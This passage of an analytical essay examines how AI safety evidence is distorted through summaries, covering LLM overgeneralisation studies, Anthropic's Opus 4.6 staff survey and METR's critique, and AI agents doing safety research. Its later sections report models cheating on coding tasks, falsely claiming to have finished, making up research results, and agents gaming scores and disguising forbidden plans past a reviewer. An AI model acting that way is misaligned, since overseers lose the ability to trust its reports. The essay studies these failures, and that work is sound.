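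Medical experts had also summarised the full-length articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which allowed a comparison with human writers. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The human writers were specialists addressing other specialists, and press officers might have done less well.

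Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest test of 2026 models, but it examines research reports that AI agents write from many documents, so it is not a direct repeat. A model first picked out each report's main claims. For each claim, one agent searched the cited documents for support, and a second looked for anything that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then weighed the claim against both sets of evidence and scored it from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

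The judge gave a score of 3 or more to at least 22% of claims for each of seven systems on each of four sets of questions. On the largest set, the share was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures are approximate. A human annotator who scored a sample gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored that high, although two humans also disagreed with each other fairly often.

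Models from 2026 still tend to overstate findings, as far as two different measures can establish, although the ranking of the companies has changed. Claude models stayed closest to the originals in 2025, but a year later they overstated about twice as many claims as the two GPT-5.6 models. A model's record of careful summaries therefore seems to be weak evidence of how carefully its successors will summarise.

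Singha Roy and colleagues also describe a change missing from the table above, which they call unsupported composition. In one report, an agent claimed that three techniques for reducing computing costs would together keep a very large AI model from slowing down. The cited papers supported each technique in particular settings, but nobody had tested them together. A writer could easily make the same mistake with three separately tested safeguards.

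Agents also overstated findings more when asked to choose between two approaches, because they dropped qualifications to justify the choice. A board that asks only whether a model is safe may invite the same response.

### From journals to newspapers

People also broaden findings, often early in the chain. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) traced health research from 20 leading UK universities through 462 press releases and 668 news stories. They compared these with the journal articles to look for three kinds of exaggeration: stronger advice to readers, stronger causal claims from correlations, and conclusions about humans from studies of animals, cells or simulations.

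| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, when the press release contained it | News stories, when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues rated the causal claims on a seven-point scale. Its upper steps run from wine "is associated with" cancer, through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase", to "increases". A writer who moves a claim up one step can always say that the difference is a matter of style, but after two or three writers have done this, a correlation can end up reported as a cause.

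Most of the exaggeration in science news was already in the universities' press releases, although journalists often get the blame. The figures show an association, which may arise because press officers and journalists are tempted to exaggerate the same findings for the same reasons. If the universities' writers did introduce most of the errors, the corresponding place to look first in an AI assessment is the developer's initial write-up of its results, followed by the board summary.

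When a finding is retold, the direction in which it changes can depend on what the teller already believes. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) gave one person media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person told a second about it in open conversation, the second told a third, and so on through up to ten people. In one of the 15 chains, which the researchers describe as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next link and 3 reached the end, all distorted. People further along added 7 new pieces, 2 of which also reached the end.

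As people passed on information about triclosan, the overall impression lasted longer than the facts. Positive statements disappeared faster than negative ones, so the chemical sounded steadily more dangerous. People tended to leave out statements that conflicted with their own view of the risk, although this correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then shifted their own view towards the message they had heard and passed on the result.

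These chains leaned towards alarm because most participants were already somewhat worried. By contrast, *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* reports that when participants could send each other "safe" or "danger" signals, false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. Writers at an AI company may well be closer to this second case, since they know the model, have seen it work and would like to release it, though neither experiment tested anyone in that position.

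### Summaries of summaries

A board summary loses information because its writer has to leave things out and because the writer works from a text that someone else has already shortened. Experimenters can separate these two causes by comparing the last summary in a chain with a summary of the same length written directly from the original.

*Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) reports an experiment in repeated summarisation using 16 medical abstracts of about 2,000 characters. Online workers cut each abstract to 1,000 characters, others cut the result to 500, and so on down to 64. A control group wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the original abstracts. At a given length, the chained summaries stated the original study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the controls. Chaining reduced accuracy more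 for the conclusion than for details such as who took part.

Workers who started from a good intermediate summary produced less distorted texts than those who started from the full abstract, apparently because someone had already separated the essential points from the rest. A careful system card could help the writer of a board summary in the same way.

AI agents show a similar loss, and for them the cause is clearer. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its complete history. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All the rules fitted into 300 characters, so lack of space alone could not explain a failure. All six AI models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had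 learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

Liu then varied what the agents could see. Giving each new player the complete record removed the loss, so changing players did not itself cause it. In another version, players still received only a 300-character note, but its writer could read the record of every earlier round. In the stronger models, this recovered 70–82% of the loss on the games where the loss was largest, with notes no longer than before. One model's notes contained 47% of the rules, up from 24%.

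Some rules become visible only across several rounds of the game. A player who sees one round and one note may record a guess, or leave out an oddity that seems meaningless. Something similar could happen in an assessment if the same unexplained result appeared once in each of five rounds of testing. Each summary might reasonably omit it as a one-off, and someone who read only the summaries could not discover that it had recurred.

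Copying is much easier than summarising. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had AI models pass on a brief of twelve facts in full, six times in a row. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in each of five formats, while a small model (1.5 billion parameters) kept 61–82%. Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains, and the wrong name reached the end in 83–100% of them, depending on the format. Nothing in the message could have revealed the error, so a model copying it faithfully had no way to correct it. Liu's and Zeng's papers are both single-author preprints about artificial tasks, and their exact percentages may not carry over to real reports.

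When small models translate a text many times, its meaning can change badly, even though translation is supposed to preserve it. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hit it and caused an explosion on the road. Texts translated through French kept far more of their meaning. Few safety claims pass through 100 links, so the experiment is better evidence that errors accumulate than of how fast they accumulate in practice.

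### What reduces the loss

Telling a model to be accurate can make its summaries less accurate. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a simple request for a summary. The number of summaries with such conclusions rose from 46 to 87 out of 100 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people who try not to think of something often think of it, but they did not test this.

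More specific instructions have worked better. The best format in Zeng's test was ordinary prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes exactly as written. With this format, the strong model kept all the facts after six steps, and the small model kept 82% of them. But no instruction can enable a writer to report evidence it has never seen. When Liu told agents in the chain to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out or left open, it made little difference.

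In a study by Singha Roy and colleagues, research agents seldom read the documents they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna relied mostly on search excerpts of a few hundred characters. The researchers had both models write their reports again with the full documents, with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or with both.

| What the model received | Overstated claims, GPT-5.6 Luna | Overstated claims, Claude Sonnet 5 |
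|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination cut overstatement by more than half in both models, mostly by removing conclusive language and adding limits, while the main message often stayed the same. The reports also became 30–40% longer, which is a real drawback for a busy board. Even with the combination, one in eight claims from the better model was materially overstated.

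Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, also seems to help. In Peters and Chin-Yee's data, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Mohamed and colleagues reduced distortion with lower temperatures and stricter prompts, but did not eliminate it. People who use a chatbot through its ordinary website often cannot change the temperature.

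Human writers may leave out caveats because they fear that nobody will read a hedged story. Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats reduced news coverage. Newspapers covered 69% of the press releases that had a caveat on a causal claim and 51% of those without one, although few releases had caveats and the difference could be due to chance. Exaggerated releases did not get significantly more coverage either. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that press releases later overstated causal claims less often, which suggests that the habit can change.

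Writers can also keep some of the original wording. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that summaries that kept more of the original's key phrases distorted its meaning less than those that paraphrased it. In the network-intrusion example, the engineers reported the time limit, the score and the six crashes in 19 words, which would have fit in the board summary.

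## From sixteen survey answers to a finding of very low risk

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that the model could not replace even its most junior researchers. Later that month, the company rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. Anthropic published much of the evidence for these judgements, and METR then reviewed it with access to unpublished documents. Outsiders can therefore trace the reasoning almost from the first survey answers to the final rating, which is unusual for an AI system.

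### Why a survey carried the weight

A model that can do AI research by itself might speed up the development of its successors until nobody can assess their risks in time. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a model reaches the capability threshold for this risk if it can take over all the work of a remote junior researcher at Anthropic. The overseers, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive, received the testing teams' report summarising their findings and a critique of it by another internal team.

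Anthropic had built automated tests to show that a model was below this threshold, but passing them does not show whether a model has reached it. A model that fails most of the tasks a junior researcher can do is clearly not a substitute for one, but a model that passes may still be unable to run a vague project for a week.

Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. It made the training of a small language model run 34 times faster, compared with 4 times for an expert's solution. It sped up a piece of low-level code by a factor of 190 with Anthropic's standard scaffolding and 427 with an experimental version. Anthropic estimates that a factor of 300 takes an expert about 40 hours. On a second set of tasks, based on Anthropic's own research projects, Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it had reached the threshold. It fell short on the hardest parts of two tasks,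 one of which was to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. But Anthropic considered the tests saturated, meaning that models now did too well on them for the scores to be informative.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. It had also looked at how employees used the model, and found a "significant number" of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward, though it gave no figure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that Anthropic had gone ahead based on an employee survey once its usual methods no longer worked. He still agreed with the decision to release the model under its existing safeguards, and thought other companies' systems were worse.

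### Sixteen people and one question

Anthropic asked sixteen members of its technical staff whether, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic later gave METR the list of questions, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* contains details that the system card lacks. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have been just as reassuring if all sixteen had put the chance at 40% as if they had all put it at 1%.

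METR thought that the form's title, its opening line and the label on one table could also nudge people towards a low answer. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", ASL-4 being the next level in Anthropic's scale of safeguards. The opening line described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling staff what the survey was for.

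Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude. This time it included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic explained that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, although people with little experience of a model are poorly placed to judge it. The new group reported smaller productivity gains than the heaviest users had, with a median of 100% and a range from 30% to 700%.

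Eleven of the sixteen respondents said a replacement was unlikely within three months, three considered it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many such answers would count against the model. It expected a model at the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" from most or all parts of the company. Five out of sixteen might not have met that description even if everyone had stood by their first answer.

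Anthropic then contacted the five individually. Several had given other answers that fitted badly with their view of the model. For example, some thought it unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, or reported very little benefit from using it. After the follow-ups, four of the five were recorded as putting the chance below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

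Anthropic was sensible to ask people to explain puzzling answers, but it asked only those whose answers pointed to a higher risk. If five of the sixteen had misread the question or changed their minds, some of the other eleven might have done so too. Someone who imagined replacing a senior researcher, for instance, would have ticked "unlikely" and not been asked to explain. METR noted that people may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

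The written comments were probably better evidence than the count because they described specific weaknesses that a colleague could check. Staff said the model could sometimes finish a week of junior-level work in less than a day with some guidance, but that it lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise a plan when new information came in.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's activities as a whole and lists automated research as one of four threats. For this threat, Anthropic drew on the system card, and the wording changed several times before it reached the report.

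| Stage | Wording or result | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 "unlikely", 3 likely, 2 already possible | |
| After the follow-ups | 15 "unlikely", 1 without a direct answer | Four people have moved to "unlikely". |
| Anthropic's system card, account of the survey | All five had meant "an easier or different threshold" or had "more pessimistic views" on reflection | Readers can no longer tell that an answer is missing. |
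| The same card, summary of results | "0 of 16 participants believed" the model could become a replacement | The missing answer counts as a "no", and the first answers have gone. |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, table of evidence | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" | A reader has to look up the card to learn about the first answers. |
| The same report, on capabilities | "not at (or very close to)" full automation, so risks are "low for the time being" | The claim now covers research in several fields, and it concerns risk. |
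| The same report, overall assessment | Risk of a catastrophe "very low" | "Low" has become "very low", and "for the time being" has gone. |

The miscount was already in the system card. The longer account of the survey in the same document is roughly accurate, because someone who was "answering something different" could loosely be described as having a different threshold in mind. The shorter sentence is inaccurate because it counts a person who never answered as having said no. Others then repeated the shorter version, including SmarterX, a marketing blog, which wrote that none of the sixteen employees believed the model could be a replacement within three months.

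The Risk Report also omits the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements to scaffolding and tools. METR called this a minor issue that made the report "slightly overstate" the result. It may be more serious than that, because whether the model reaches the threshold seems to depend a good deal on the scaffolding. In the system card, Anthropic mentions that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with "sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling", and on the low-level code task an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's best result. Readers therefore need to know how much improvement the respondents had in mind.

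One of the changes was sound. The survey was about a single junior job, whereas the Risk Report was about all the activities needed for research in a field, and a model that cannot do the first presumably cannot do the second. This harder standard also helps to explain why Anthropic wrote in the report's executive summary that Opus 4.6 was "far from" full automation, after describing in the system card a "gray zone" in which the margin to the threshold was unclear. In the body of the report, Anthropic also acknowledged that it was harder to rule out that the model met the lower standard than it had been for past models. But a board member who read only the executive summary would not have learned that Anthropic had called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" a few weeks earlier.

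The step from capability to risk is harder to justify. The chance of a catastrophe of this kind is the chance that the model can automate research, multiplied by the chance that automation leads to a catastrophe. Anthropic based its finding of "very low" risk on the model's limited capabilities, which concern the first factor. The survey put that factor between 0% and 50%, and the saturated tests could not narrow the range much.

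### METR's nine issues

METR looked at five claims in the section on automated research. For each, it asked whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself agreed. On the first two questions, a claim could receive one of three ratings:

- "Sufficient" meant no issues, or only minor ones unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion.
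- "Significant issue(s)" meant that at least one problem made the claim, or part of it, meaningfully uncertain without affecting the key conclusion.
- "Critical issue(s)" meant a problem severe enough for METR to disagree significantly with the key conclusion.

It similarly rated individual problems as minor, significant or critical. In its original review, it raised five significant issues and four minor ones.

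| Issue | METR's rating | Effect on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything below 50% | Significant | The survey could not separate a remote chance from a substantial one. |
| People may misjudge how AI affects their own work | Significant | All sixteen could err in the same direction. |
| Anthropic ruled out only full automation | Significant | A model that greatly speeds up research under human direction could pose the same danger. |
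| AI research stood in for every other field | Significant | The conclusion covers fields for which the report gives no explicit argument. |
| A missing answer counted as a "no" | Significant | Fifteen became sixteen. |
| Anthropic followed up only the higher answers | Minor | "Unlikely" rose from eleven to fifteen. |
| The title and wording hinted at a low answer | Minor | Some people may have leaned towards "unlikely", but nobody can say how many. |
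| Only sixteen people took part | Minor | A few different answers would have changed the picture. |
| The word "modest" was missing | Minor | The result seems to cover larger improvements than the survey did. |

The missing answer and the missing word were errors because Anthropic's text did not match the survey. The rest were defensible judgement calls, but they contributed far more to the finding. If Anthropic had written "15 of 16" and put "modest" back, every sentence about the survey would have been accurate, and the survey would still have shown only that fifteen people thought the chance was below 50%.

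The third issue also affects a passage that METR did not single out. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic described the dangerous capability as the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. It judged that its models fell short of this "in light of the above analysis", but that analysis was mostly about full automation. The main evidence on acceleration was the staff's productivity estimates and plots from which Anthropic concluded, with "low confidence", that progress had been fairly steady.

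METR recommended adding an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, more respondents and a description of how long each had used the model. Better answer options would probably help more than a larger sample. The sixteen respondents were colleagues who judged the same model on the same form, so their errors are likely correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and adding respondents would barely raise that number.

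### A split verdict

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but concluded that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish" this. If it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low.

METR changed its mind because of outside evidence. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, which had by then been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately sent METR further material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped, but METR still thought it needed the outside evidence. By the time METR published its review in early May, the three months the survey asked about had more or less passed, so its reviewers could also compare part of the forecast with what had happened.

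The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, because a company that had automated much of its research might keep quiet about it. But neither kind of evidence depended on what sixteen employees thought.

METR checked Anthropic's argument and found it insufficient, but agreed, based on separate evidence, that the risk is very low. A reader who sees only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would naturally assume that these outside experts had accepted the argument. The separate evidence gives this reader somewhat better grounds for confidence in Opus 4.6 than they realise, but they would trust the survey method too much and could carry that trust over to the next model. Part of the evidence that persuaded METR in May came from months of public use, which a company cannot have when deciding whether to release a model, so it was not available in February. A reader who sees only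 the word "inadequate" could make the opposite mistake and conclude that Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

The ratings can mislead in the same way, because they partly reflect how much other evidence the reviewer had. Whether METR rates an issue "critical" depends on whether it would change METR's view of the key conclusion. METR rated none of the issues critical, but it had outside evidence supporting that conclusion. Without that evidence, METR wrote, it would have asked for much more information and rated some of the issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. The scale also applies to each issue separately, although five significant issues might together defeat an argument even if none could do so alone.

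METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation and that the risk was very low. It is especially easy to miss that METR answered "Uncertain" on whether the first point was enough to consider the risk low.

### The terms of the review and the missing correction

METR began work on 6 March under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered its reviews on 27 April. Anthropic could ask for sensitive passages to be redacted, and METR could have indicated that this had happened, but there were no redactions. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to remove from future agreements.

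A company's veto over reviews of its report is a serious weakness in principle, because the company could allow favourable reviews and block critical ones. Here METR judged the evidence inadequate and published its review, so Anthropic evidently did not use its veto to avoid embarrassment. METR was also free throughout to tell people it was reviewing the report, so if Anthropic had blocked publication, outsiders could at least have noticed that a review they had heard about never appeared.

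METR delivered its review in two versions. The original covers the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version accounts for two changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, which were to state that one respondent never directly answered and to restore the word "modest". METR therefore dropped those two issues and wrote that it had no issues with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. A footnote explains that this statement assumes Anthropic makes the changes. METR recommended that people read the original.

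It is not clear whether Anthropic ever made the correction. A copy of the Risk Report saved on 26 February contains the original sentence, but that copy predates the review, and no corrected version has been found. Until one is, quoting the updated review is risky, because METR is approving the presentation of a report that readers may not be able to find. Someone who missed the footnote would think the approval applied to the version they have.

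### Anthropic's side

Most of what critics know about this survey comes from Anthropic. It published the 11–3–2 split in the system card, where it also disclosed that it had contacted the five and briefly described what they told it. The Risk Report's description of the survey includes the phrase "with over 50% probability" right beside the claim that none of the participants believed the threshold was met, so a careful reader could have spotted the weakness METR criticised most. Anthropic also told METR about the missing answer in correspondence, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide it.

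Anthropic also acknowledged that the judgement was fragile. In the system card, it said it expected such assessments "to become substantially more ambiguous in the future" and warned that models would probably cross the threshold soon. The Risk Report has only milder warnings, for example that the point was "getting harder to demonstrate".

The survey also affected the safeguards less than its prominence suggests. Under the policy in force when Anthropic released the model, crossing the threshold would have required a certain level of security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic already had the security, and because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, it wrote a report on sabotage risks anyway, which METR reviewed separately. A less favourable survey might therefore have changed little about the release.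 It could have changed the Risk Report, though, because Anthropic had committed to making its reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 lacked this ability.

### Later models

By the time METR published its verdict, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that neither the Risk Report nor its own review applied to that model. According to hugobowne's third-party summary, *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 as the formal baseline for assessing Mythos Preview in the new model's system card. Using the previous model as a baseline is normal practice, but it means that part of the new assessment starts from the old one, so any doubt about the assessment of Opus 4.6 could carry over to that of Mythos Preview.

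By late May, Anthropic was arguing by comparison with its other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. This is a reasonable shortcut for a model that really is weaker than one already in use, and it avoids asking staff the same awkward question again. But the assessment of every weaker model then depends on Anthropic's judgement about the strongest one, and the comparison cannot reveal an error in that judgement.

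In August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document. By then, its definition of the threshold involved "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*. This is closer to what METR had asked for, because progress can double while humans still direct the work. Anthropic can also try to measure a doubling over time, instead of asking employees to imagine a replacement for a colleague. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

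In the February survey, by contrast, the median respondent estimated a productivity gain of 100%. Both figures can be right, since researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Or the staff may have overestimated their gains, which would support METR's doubts about asking them.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating, and still considered the most serious risks low, though not as low as before. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, and the rating for automated research "stays at 'low'", with noticeably less conviction. But February's report rated this risk "very low" in its summary table and "low" in its body. If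 the August rating is "low", it is one step higher than the rating in the February table, but a reader of the blog would think it had not changed.

The August report may also have had less outside scrutiny. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz published *Anthropic Risk Report*.

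## AI agents as authors and reviewers of safety evidence

The most important evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 came from sixteen employees who filled in a form and colleagues who interpreted their answers. AI agents now do a growing share of such work. In a January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike reported that at Anthropic, Claude wrote almost all of the research code, ran standard evaluations mostly by itself and did most of the reading of test transcripts. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend.) Leike's preferred measure of alignment also relied on AI. An AI auditor puts the model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave. A second AI then reads the exchange and scores it.

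AI systems produce the first two links of the chain, the test run and the score. If they also write the analysis and review each other's drafts, the overseer may be the first person to look closely at any of it. The agents may also be copies of a single model, and the model they assess may be their successor.

### How an assessment could fail without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, who described the ten papers with a shared theory, imagine a programme in which each generation of AI helps to assess the next. Agent N and human researchers study the next model, Agent N+1, and produce an "overall safety assessment", a calibrated estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Estimates are calibrated if, for example, claims given a 90% probability turn out to be true nine times in ten. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1,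 which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The assessment can be a safety case, a risk report or somebody's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues mention Anthropic's staff survey as one way humans might assemble it in the early stages.

The argument assumes that no agent deliberately sabotages the research, although Bowkis and colleagues consider sabotage a real danger. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe, because the developer would then at least know that it had failed. They are concerned about a programme that ends with a convincing assessment and a dangerous model, even though no agent was working towards that result. Agents in this programme can still cut corners, since an agent that cheats on a test to get a better score need not have a hidden goal.

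Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria. Others lack them, but people still judge them well. Everyone can recognise a bus in a picture, for example, although nobody can fully specify what one looks like. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted on little evidence that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory corrected them. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe may discover the mistake only from the model's behaviour after release, when it could be too late.

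Judging what a test result implies is a task of this sort. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers to honesty tests or signals inside the model. Someone has to decide how much these measurements reveal about the behaviour that matters. An agent that learned to do this from flawed human feedback will repeat the flaw, and reviewers with the same flaw will approve its work. The mistake is in a single study, where a better reviewer could in principle find it.

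Combining studies is just as difficult, because sound studies can share a source that nobody notices, as the ten papers did. A reviewer could check each study and find no error, since the misstatement first appears in the assessment.

At first, humans would do most of the difficult judging, while agents wrote code and ran tests. But even an agent that only runs tests has to choose which behaviour to look for and how to describe an ambiguous transcript, and these choices affect what the humans conclude. Later, agents would invent the measures and write the assessments, and humans would evaluate the results, as a funding body does with its grants.

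### Why reviewers might miss an agent's mistakes

Human researchers make the same mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think that an agent's mistakes will be harder to catch.

Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes only the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 90, and training removes 80 of those 90. The reports now contain 20 errors instead of 100, but reviewers would miss half of those that remain, up from a tenth. A reviewer who used to find 90 errors and now finds 10 may conclude that the work is almost free of errors. Bowkis and colleagues think that training could also make the hidden errors steadily harder to spot.

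Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. This mistake is quick to fix once someone notices it.

Copies of one model share their training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they probably share blind spots too. Agents can also produce more studies than people have time to read, and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections. If agents design the measures too, a flaw in one measure affects every study that uses that measure as a target.

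The last reason concerns systems far beyond human ability. Making them safe may depend on arguments that humans can't follow, however long they spend reviewing them. The other four reasons could already apply to research by current agents. Bowkis and colleagues support these four with examples but don't compare the error rates of human and AI researchers. They conclude only that AI research could contain more errors after review than similar human research.

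### How often models overstate their work

The evidence that models misreport what they have done is firmer. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Apollo Research had found that the previous model, GPT-5.4, did so in 7%. Because these tests leave no honest way to succeed, the rates for ordinary work are probably much lower.

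Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check, and much of the work in a safety assessment fits that description. The report is based on one researcher's experience.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in autonomous coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI looked at its own employees' real coding tasks and found that in about 0.25% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples included making up research results.

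That is one task in 400. The figure includes other misconduct, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, but probably excludes cases where an agent merely oversold a weak result. At this rate, a programme of 1,600 studies would have about four serious incidents on average, and nobody would know in advance which studies to check.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a strong result in favour of automation. They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about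 30 minutes and received a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks so that success on one could not make up for failure on another. Agents never saw the test questions, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

The leading methods reduced all ten failures, even on a benchmark the agents had not known about. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The agents could learn from their scores, while the humans could not revise an idea after submitting it. Each winning method was also the best of roughly 150.

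This result is compatible with the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, because each method's success was measured on benchmarks chosen in advance. Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Choosing the benchmarks still required human judgement, and the choice mattered because agents that worked towards only one benchmark did not find methods that helped more generally.

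The experiment also gives some support to the worry about shared blind spots. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98% used the same basic approach, and 95% of the methods against power-seeking were variations on another single approach. Shared weights may not be the cause, because the agents read the same literature survey and could see one another's results, and human researchers also tend to converge on popular approaches.

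Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, and in 8 it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the agents, the reviewer that approved the code, and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the count may leave out cheating that the model tends to overlook in its own work.

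In a smaller study closer to the generational programme, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit as its target, so the score is weaker evidence of how the early version would behave elsewhere.

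### Two rejected papers

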